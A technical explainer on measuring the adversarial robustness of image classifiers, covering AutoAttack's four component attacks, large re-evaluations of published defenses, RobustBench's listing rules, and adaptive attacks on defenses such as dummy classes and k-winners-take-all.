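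The original version of FAB picks the nearest boundary at each iteration, which requires a gradient for every class. This takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version that handles one wrong class at a time.

### An attack that uses no gradients

The fourth attack, Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), needs only the model's class scores, so missing or misleading gradients do not affect it. For an l-infinity limit, it works as follows.

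1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, add either 2ε or −2ε throughout the square, again at random.
3. Project the image back into the ball. Every value in the square is then ε above or ε below its original, unless it has reached the end of the pixel range.
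4. Run the model and keep the change if it brings the correct class's score closer to the highest wrong score. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on.

AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4.

The shape matters because most image classifiers apply small square filters to the image, and a square completely covers more of these filters than other shapes of the same area. In a test on an ordinary ImageNet network, successful attacks averaged 73 queries when they changed squares and 339 when they changed the same number of scattered pixels.

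Square Attack can be much stronger than PGD on a model with masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit model whose accuracy fell to 70.6% after one run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries per image, reduced it to 2.6%. On models with useful gradients, Square Attack usually does worse than the other attacks because it doesn't use them.

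### The standard configuration

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in a fixed order. The target classes are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes for an image that survives all four attacks, as counted by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

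| Attack | Goal | Budget | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | raise the loss | 100 iterations | 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | raise the targeted DLR loss | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | find the smallest change | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | raise the margin | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is 9,727 passes. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the remaining attacks are not run on it, so vulnerable images usually need far fewer passes than robust ones.

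AutoAttack takes the worst of the four results for each image, so it misses a vulnerable image only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety of the attacks can therefore matter more than their individual strength. Suppose an attack misses 20% of the vulnerable images. Adding a stronger version that misses 15%, all of which the first also misses, would reduce the combined misses to 15%. Adding instead a weaker attack that misses 40%, but independently of the first, would reduce them to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

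Real attacks don't all fail on the same inputs, though their failures are not independent. Targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 33.61%, and FAB alone reduced it to 31.19%. All four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%, even though the other two reduced it only to 59.09% and 64.22% on their own.

### Where each attack fails

Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one of the models that Croce and Hein tested. The table gives each attack's largest shortfall, which is a model's accuracy under that attack minus its accuracy under the most successful of the four. All three models are CIFAR-10 classifiers.

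| Attack | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under the best of the four | Shortfall, in points | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 | k-winners-take-all |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 | a replacement for the usual training loss |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 | k-winners-take-all |
| Square Attack | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 | a penalty based on the model's gradients |

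Targeted Auto-PGD is the most reliable of the four by this measure. It did worst on the k-winners-take-all network, whose output changes in jumps. On the same network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did best. The figure for Square Attack comes from the main set of models, and its shortfall was 88.5 points on another model tested at a smaller limit.

These shortfalls are lower bounds on the attack gap, because all four attacks may miss the same images. For example, the k-winners-take-all network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack alone on 500 images, with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts. The standard result was at least about 10 points too high because one component's budget was too small. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and do not claim that it is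 the strongest possible attack.

### The version for randomized models

For models that make random choices, Croce and Hein changed the attacks in several ways.

- Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, following the expectation over transformation method. It runs once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the untargeted DLR loss.
- Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the loss on average over 20 runs of the model. To limit the cost, it makes 1,000 attempts instead of 5,000.
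- FAB is left out. It returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer.

They then classified each altered image five times. For each test image, they kept the altered version that the model misclassified most often and reported the average accuracy over the five runs.

Cross-entropy was the most effective loss on the randomized models, although it was the least reliable on deterministic ones. Increasing it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the decision has changed, so the model is less likely to return to the right answer by chance. On one of the randomized models, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with the DLR loss, while FAB reduced it only to 63.07%.

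A tester has to know which version to use. The developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases in which the standard version might be unsuitable, according to their notes as copied on Ecosyste.ms.

### Which of the four attacks are needed

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time and measured how many more images each one broke. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three came from RobustBench and had useful gradients, and the fourth was a k-winners-take-all network. The table gives the share of images broken at a limit of 8/255, without random starting points.

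| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the first three models, FAB and Square Attack together added at most one image in 1,000. On the first model, they used 78% of the queries and added nothing. Random starting points and averaged gradients also made little difference, usually 0.1 points or less.

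Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two versions of Auto-PGD for ordinary robust models and keeping the full set for models with suspected gradient masking. But a tester may not suspect gradient masking when it is present. On the fourth model, the shorter test would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10.9 points, and a tester could not have detected the error from that test's result alone.

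The order of the attacks also affects these results. FAB received only the images that Auto-PGD failed to break, so its small contribution does not mean it is a weak attack. It helped on several of the older models that Croce and Hein tested, including the one for which the four attacks together reached 29.35%.

AutoAttack was still a common reference in 2026, for example in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), but some researchers shorten it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 iterations instead of 100, and covers a quarter of the test images. The paper acknowledges that this shortened version misses some borderline images. Using fewer iterations and attacks can raise the reported accuracy, so the result is not directly comparable with one from the full AutoAttack.

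### Cheaper attacks with similar results

Later attacks save computation by searching more selectively. Liu and colleagues developed Adaptive Auto Attack, which uses better starting directions and stops early on images that seem hard to break. They report that it lowered accuracy further than existing methods did on all of nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to determine how to combine AutoAttack's own components.

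Melamed and colleagues improved the choice of target classes. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, out of 999, and these are not always the easiest to reach. Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the correct class's, and the gap shrinks by 10 per unit of distance the input moves. Another class is 3 below, but its gap shrinks by 30 per unit. If the logits are linear, reaching the first class takes a change of 0.2 and reaching the second takes only 0.1. Their method, MALT, divides the gap by the rate at which it shrinks for each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs Auto-PGD against the nine with the smallest ratios. The original FAB ranks classes by the same kind of ratio, but the targeted version in AutoAttack does not.

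MALT needs 1,900 passes for an image that withstands the attack, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727. On the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models that Melamed and colleagues tested, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had broken and on some others. In two of their examples, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the robustness of those models, even though their gradients were useful enough for Auto-PGD to find the adversarial examples it missed. But MALT relies entirely on gradients, so these results do not show that it could replace Square Attack on a model that masks them.

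In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed the loss instead. They maximize the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, using the two-stage method from Ma and colleagues. On 29 leading RobustBench models, their attack generally did better than earlier single attacks. Unlike the DLR loss, this loss depends on the scale of the logits. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes, as it does with cross-entropy. The attack may therefore work well on the leaderboard models and still fail on a model with very large logits.

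## What re-evaluations of many published models found

Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, researchers can run it unchanged on many models and compare each result with the figure in the original paper. If both tests use the same model and the same images, then

published figure − new figure = (attack gap of the old test) − (attack gap of the new test).

The last term is never negative, so the published figure overstated R by at least the drop. The size of the new test's own gap can't be determined from the drop. A drop of zero could mean that both tests were good or that both missed the same adversarial examples.

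### The 2020 AutoAttack survey

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was less than 4 percentage points for 24 models, between 4 and 10 for 11, and more than 10 for 13, including 8 with a drop of more than 30. The median drop was 3.9 points and the mean was 10.6. The table shows some of the results.

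| Defense | Dataset | Published | AutoAttack | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearization | CIFAR-10 | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% | −1.12 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Replacement training loss, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 43.48% | −11.52 |
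| Replacement training loss alone | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Kernelized manifold mapping | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% | −64.25 |

In the first row, the designers had tested their model with PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Their result suggests that a careful designer could already get a figure as low as AutoAttack's, at least for a model with useful gradients.

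Robust accuracy fell much more for some models than for others, which changed their ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training had a published figure of 47.04% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Seven models had higher published figures than this baseline but lower AutoAttack scores.

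The choice of loss explains much of the drop in accuracy. On four of the models that lost more than 20 points, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy slightly above the published figure. It left the model trained with adversarial interpolation at 71.40%, for example, while the untargeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 49.40%, and the targeted version, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 37.54%. Across all 49 models, the targeted DLR attack alone brought accuracy below the published figure for 45, but the cross-entropy attack did so for only 21.

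The small drops are harder to interpret. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, and a figure near 50% from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Croce and Hein also had to retrain some models from the designers' code, and a retrained copy can differ from the original. A drop of one or two points may therefore come partly from sampling error or retraining, though neither could plausibly produce a drop of 30 points.

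### Which models a survey includes

Croce and Hein took their models, including the randomized ones described below, from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. They used the original networks if these were public or the designers sent them, and otherwise retrained the models if code was available. Several designers did not reply or could not provide a model or code, so the evaluation leaves out their defenses.

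Defenses whose designers did not share their code are missing, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Designers who share their code may test more carefully, in which case the missing defenses would have done worse. But some designers may have failed to reply for reasons unrelated to how carefully they tested. The 49 models are also not independent, because some papers contributed two or more. Thirteen of the 49 lost more than 10 points, but this share is not a reliable estimate for all published defenses.

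The survey is an even poorer guide to later papers, many of which report AutoAttack results themselves. Repeating the survey on those papers would compare one set of AutoAttack results with another, so the drops in measured robustness would be close to zero even if AutoAttack had missed many adversarial examples.

A re-evaluation can also use attacks that are too weak. Croce and colleagues point out that RayS, a leaderboard based on an attack that sees only the predicted class, often gives higher robust accuracy than the original papers did, and that another large comparison did the same in a few cases. Several established attacks used together can also overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the attack that searches the linear regions of a ReLU network, from networks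 with about 10,000 units to networks with more than 2.8 million. It compared this attack with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, another gradient-based attack. On some models, all three overestimated robustness to changes measured by Euclidean distance, sometimes by a large margin. The overestimation was most noticeable on models trained for l-infinity robustness or for provable robustness.

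### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein tested the randomized version of AutoAttack on defenses from three papers, which gave nine results on CIFAR-10. All nine were lower than the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. The median drop was 22.6 points, nearly six times the median drop for deterministic models.

| Defense | Limit | Published | AutoAttack |
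|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy networks | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net alone | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |

The method of counting successful attacks does not explain these drops, because one wrong answer was not enough for an image to count as broken. The published figures for JEM are approximate because its designers presented most of their results as graphs.

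Croce and Hein tested three versions of JEM, an energy-based classifier. They used the ordinary deterministic attacks on only JEM-0, in which randomness has little influence, then tested the other two versions on the same altered images. JEM-10 classified 9.92% of them correctly, only 3.6 points more than JEM-0. The published difference between JEM-10 and JEM-0 was about 28 points, so most of the apparent benefit came from attacks that failed on JEM-10.

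Nine results from three papers are too few to establish that randomized defenses generally have larger attack gaps, but they are consistent with the earlier experiments on stochastic gradients.

### One network under years of attack

Surveys test many models once, whereas a public challenge keeps one model fixed while the attacks improve. For *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network against PGD and invited anyone to attack it by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers checked that the changes were within the limit and ran the network on the images.

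The organizers kept the network's weights secret at first. During that period, the most successful attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. They released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard, for white-box attacks, in November. The table lists some of its entries.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
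| May 2018 | Gradient attack with the best target class | 88.85% |
| January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

R did not change, so the single PGD run overstated it by at least 4.52 points. Fifty restarts lowered the estimate by 2.90 points on the first day, and new attacks lowered it by another 1.62 over almost four years. The organizers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

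AutoAttack measures a robust accuracy of 88.50% for this network. The best entry breaks a net 50 more images, so AutoAttack's fixed protocol overstates robustness by at least half a percentage point, even on one of the most heavily tested networks in the field.

*CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set up the same contest for a CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In December 2017, one run of PGD with 20 steps reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. By August 2018, ten restarts of the same attack had lowered it to 45.21%, and a new attack had lowered it to 44.71%. AutoAttack reached 44.04% in 2020. When Croce and colleagues looked at the leaderboard in 2021, the best attack led the second by only 0.03 percentage points, and the second led the third by 0.04.

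The leading attacks thus seem to be converging, and on MNIST they include Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It would be surprising if such different methods all missed a large set of adversarial examples for the same reason. But without a proof for the remaining images, we can't conclude that R is close to 88% or 44%. The evidence also covers only two networks, both trained with PGD. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested new attacks on these networks so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them and work less well on other networks.

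### How RobustBench decides what to list

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to keep such comparisons up to date. The organizers run AutoAttack on each submitted model instead of relying on the designers' results. Designers must provide a public paper and the trained model, which can stay private. If they provide only their own AutoAttack result, the organizers may list it temporarily as unverified.

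They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions.

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This excludes defenses such as thermometer encoding. Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute function chosen for the particular defense, which is hard to standardize.
- The model makes no random choices. Besides changing the definition of robust accuracy, randomness can sometimes defeat attacks even when they average gradients.
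- The model does not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

According to Croce and colleagues, defenses that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often only make gradient-based attacks harder. They prefer reliable figures for some defenses to possibly inflated figures for all. They acknowledge that excluding defenses may bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

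The rules therefore make the listed figures more accurate partly by excluding the models on which AutoAttack is most likely to fail. AutoAttack's errors may be larger for defenses in general than for those on the leaderboard.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of some models that meet the leaderboard's rules, so the leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy. This is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid test, including attacks that outsiders submit. AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

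Croce and colleagues gave this warning because Square Attack had done better than the gradient-based attacks on the k-winners-take-all network. In the survey, this model's measured robust accuracy fell from 52.4% to 18.50%. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%, so the survey's figure was still at least 11.1 points too high.

### Leaderboard entries that later attacks lowered

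In a 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Carlini used as a test question for language models, 14 of the 95 entries had a best known robust accuracy below the one AutoAttack measured. Two of the 14 carried the warning, and their accuracy was lower by 7.1 and 11.1 percentage points. Of the other 12, one was lower by 0.37 points and the rest by 0.13 or less.

These small corrections mostly came from adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. They are good evidence that the two attacks agree on adversarially trained networks. The two columns are equal for the remaining 81 entries, but this may only mean that nobody submitted a stronger attack. Many of the older entries also have "Unknown" in the warning column.

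The largest corrections near the top of the leaderboards were to models built by adding a component to a network already listed. The first row of the next table is from the 2024 copy, and the other two are from copies of the RobustBench leaderboards stored in April 2026.

| Added component | Dataset | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
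| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, each component appeared to improve robustness by between 1.6 and 4.7 points. Under later attacks, each modified network scored below the original. For the neural ODE model, whose extra block computes its output by solving a differential equation, the later attack tested the modified network on images that Auto-PGD had produced against the original. For MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, the later attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. RobustBench now lists a third network at 68.94% with MeanSparse and 71.07% without it. These corrections remove the evidence that the components helped, but they do not prove that the components made the networks less robust.

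In all three leaderboard copies, the model with the highest AutoAttack figure was one of these modified networks. This is partly a selection effect. A large attack gap raises a model's figure just as a high R does, so choosing the highest figure tends to select models with large gaps. Suppose ten models have an R of 60%, and AutoAttack has a gap of 0.5 points on nine of them and 5 points on the tenth. The tenth will come first with 65%, although it is no more robust than the others. RobustBench ranks on the best known figure, which reduces this problem only after someone has found a better attack.

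In the April 2026 copy, the CIFAR-10 leader was a network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of the data. No outside attack had lowered its robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader had faced at least one later attack, MALT, which lowered its robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

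### Dummy classes and the wrong definition of success

AutoAttack can also fail because it optimizes for the wrong objective. A dummy-class defense for a problem with K classes gives the network 2K outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. The network is trained to activate the "cat" output for unchanged images of a cat and the "dummy cat" output for adversarial ones. When the network makes a prediction, the defense converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that pushes an image from "cat" to "dummy cat" doesn't change the final prediction.

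Let y be the correct class, y + K its dummy partner, and z_i the logit of output i. AutoAttack tries to make the correct output lose to any other output:

z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i < 0.

The final prediction is wrong only if both the correct output and its partner lose to some other output:

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) − max_(i≠y, i≠y+K) z_i < 0.

The table gives an invented example for a picture of a cat.

| Image | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | AutoAttack's condition | Final prediction |
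|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 2 | 1 | not met | cat |
| Altered image 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | met | cat |
| Altered image 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | met | dog |

Altered image 1 meets the attack's stopping condition, but if the attack stops there, a tester who checks the final prediction will count the image as robust. The attack may never reach altered image 2, which is a real adversarial example, because training makes the dummy partner the easiest output to raise and the gradients usually point toward raising it.

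Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack for the second condition. It tries to lower the correct logit and its partner together, using the rescaled cross-entropy loss described earlier for each of them. The weight on the correct class is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_(y+K)))),

and the partner gets the weight 1 − α. The attack thus concentrates on whichever of the two is currently higher without ignoring the other. For one of the defenses, the attack worked best with c at about 2. If the correct logit leads its partner by 1, this gives a weight of 0.88 to the correct class and 0.12 to the partner. With c at 100, the attack switches almost completely to the higher of the two, and it was weaker.

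Yu and colleagues attacked networks produced by three kinds of adversarial training, each combined with dummy classes, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The last column shows the results of the stronger version of their attack, which uses 1,000 steps and also targets specific wrong classes.

| Training method combined with dummy classes | Dataset | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 29.52% |
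| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-100 | 25.66% | 14.21% |

AutoAttack overstated robustness by at least 10 points in every case and by 29 points in the first. More computation would probably not have lowered its estimates much, since the new attack took only three steps to bring the first network's accuracy below AutoAttack's final figure.

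The paper's abstract and main results give 58.61% and 29.52%, but its opening chart has 56.80% and 26.42% for a defense with the same name, dataset and limit. The two pairs of numbers presumably come from different training runs or settings. The drop is about 29 points in the first pair and 30 in the second, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

This kind of defense appears to meet all three of RobustBench's conditions, since it has useful gradients, makes no random choices and runs no optimization loop. The warning based on Square Attack is also unlikely to detect the problem reliably, because all four attacks in AutoAttack try to make some other output score higher than the correct one. A tester could merge each pair of outputs into one by taking the higher logit, which would give AutoAttack the right condition for success. Yu and colleagues argue that this is still not enough,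 because the loss does not push down both outputs in the pair. In either case, the tester has to know how the defense turns its outputs into a prediction.

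## Case studies of attacks adapted to one defense

AutoAttack overstated the robustness of dummy-class networks because it does not account for how they turn their outputs into a prediction. To build an adaptive attack, a researcher studies how one defense works and designs the attack for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They designed adaptive attacks on thirteen recent defenses and found all of them weaker than the original papers had claimed.

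### How to adapt an attack

Earlier papers usually showed only the attack that finally worked. Tramèr and colleagues also describe their failed attempts, so readers can follow the procedure, which has roughly five steps.

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out what the defense computes when it classifies an image.
2. Form a hypothesis about why the original attack failed.
3. Write a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
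4. Maximize the loss, beginning with plain gradient steps and adding complexity only if they fail.
5. Study the images that survive, revise the hypothesis and repeat.

In the first step, the theory behind a defense often does not matter. One of the thirteen defenses replaces the usual training loss and comes with many proofs, but it classifies a CIFAR-10 image by finding which of ten fixed points is closest to the network's output. Tramèr and colleagues therefore minimized the distance from the output to each wrong class's point in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, while an attack using the cross-entropy loss had left it at 24%.

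Reading the code can also expose errors. Against a defense that detects adversarial examples, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with the margin loss, although these two losses usually give similar results. The defense's designers had written their own version of PGD that did not take the sign of the gradient, so its steps were tiny whenever the model was confident.

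Implausible results are a good source of hypotheses. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs, such as a single-step attack that beats one with many steps. Another sign appeared in a defense that combines several networks and treats their outputs as an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attack can turn every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes no deterministic model can be robust on more than 10% of images. The designers took the fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence against gradient masking.

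The code passed the networks' outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, a chain prone to rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary functions from their attack and used a margin loss, which reduced accuracy from the published 57% to below 20% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They then lowered it to under 5% by targeting each wrong class five times and accepting a success at any step of the attack.

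"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" recommends attacking the whole defense, including any processing of the input, and concentrating on the parts that affect the decision. One defense had three networks and computed four scores for each class. Only one of the scores differed much between classes, and an attack on that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. The defense's detector still caught some of the altered images. A second attack, on CIFAR-10, fooled both the classifier and the detector every time by changing each image until its internal features resembled those of an ordinary image from another class.

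### Which thirteen defenses, and what happened to them

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from the leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a different idea, so if they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report the results for all thirteen, so they did not pick the cases where their attacks had worked.

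The thirteen defenses were still chosen for variety, not at random. This gives unusual ideas more weight than the many variants of adversarial training, whose robustness figures mostly fell by only a few points in the AutoAttack survey. If the sample were random, thirteen failures out of thirteen would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defenses fail.

The paper says that nearly all the original evaluations included an adaptive attack, but its case reports identify three that did not, so at most ten of the thirteen did. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for defenses where both figures are accuracies at the same perturbation limit.

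| Defense | Limit | Earlier figure | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, version 1 | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
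| Adversarially trained detectors, version 2 | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

All the techniques in these attacks already existed, and sometimes better settings were enough. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, used only 10 steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three restarts. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original, reduced it to 5%. Repeating that attack a few times on the images the model still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

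Mixup inference blends the input with other images at random and averages the network's outputs. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it averaged the altered images from several separate runs of PGD, each of which had mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each gradient through the whole blending procedure. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the designers had measured for the same network without blending.

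ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding had. Adversarial training with ME-Net gave 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used during training was too weak, so the network never learned to resist the worst images.

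### k-winners-take-all

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes one designed to mask them. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has three units with outputs 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49, and k is 2, so the layer keeps the two largest outputs and sets the third to zero. The next layer multiplies the second output by 3 and the third by −4, so together they contribute 0.50 × 3 = 1.5. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the layer keeps it and sets the second to zero instead, and the contribution drops to 0.51 × (−4) = −2.04. ReLUs would have kept both outputs, and their combined contribution would have moved only from −0.46 to −0.54.

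Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will very probably change which units win. Such jumps are much rarer when the network's weights change, so ordinary training still works. Xiao and colleagues knew of BPDA but saw no smooth function that could replace their activation function, and they expected the errors of any replacement to accumulate from layer to layer.

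The designers tested a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It classified 78.9% of unchanged images correctly and 50.7% under their most successful attack (Tramèr and colleagues quote 50.0%). The same network with ReLUs scored 43.6% under attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy only to 73.4%, which the designers took as a sign that their gradients were not misleading the attacks. But transferred examples are often weak, and the designers had not tried a gradient-free attack that queries the defended network directly.

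Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from an image. The margin was roughly constant over short stretches, with sudden jumps between them, even though the largest change in the plot was only 0.1%. A gradient gives the slope within one stretch but no information about the jumps.

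This suggested measuring the slope over a wider region. A staircase has zero slope on every step, but its average height over a window wider than one step rises steadily. The attacker can estimate the slope of such an average from differences in the loss:

g = (1/(Mσ²)) · Σ_(j=1..M/2) [L(x + δ_j) − L(x − δ_j)] · δ_j.

Each δ_j is random noise with standard deviation σ, and M is the number of times the attacker runs the model. If the loss is higher at x + δ_j than at x − δ_j, the sum moves in the direction of δ_j. The paper describes its attack as an estimate from such differences, but the formula it prints averages gradients at the noisy images.

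With σ = 8/255, M = 20,000 and 100 steps, the better attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. If clean accuracy was 78.9%, the designers' attacks had succeeded on only about 36% of the vulnerable images. The better attack evaluated 2 million noisy images per attacked image, about 200 times as many passes as AutoAttack needs.

The k-winners-take-all network in the AutoAttack survey is a DenseNet-121, a different type of classifier, so its figures and the 0.16% come from different models.

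| Network | Designers' figure | AutoAttack | Lowest figure from a later or adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.4% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.7% | – | 0.16% |

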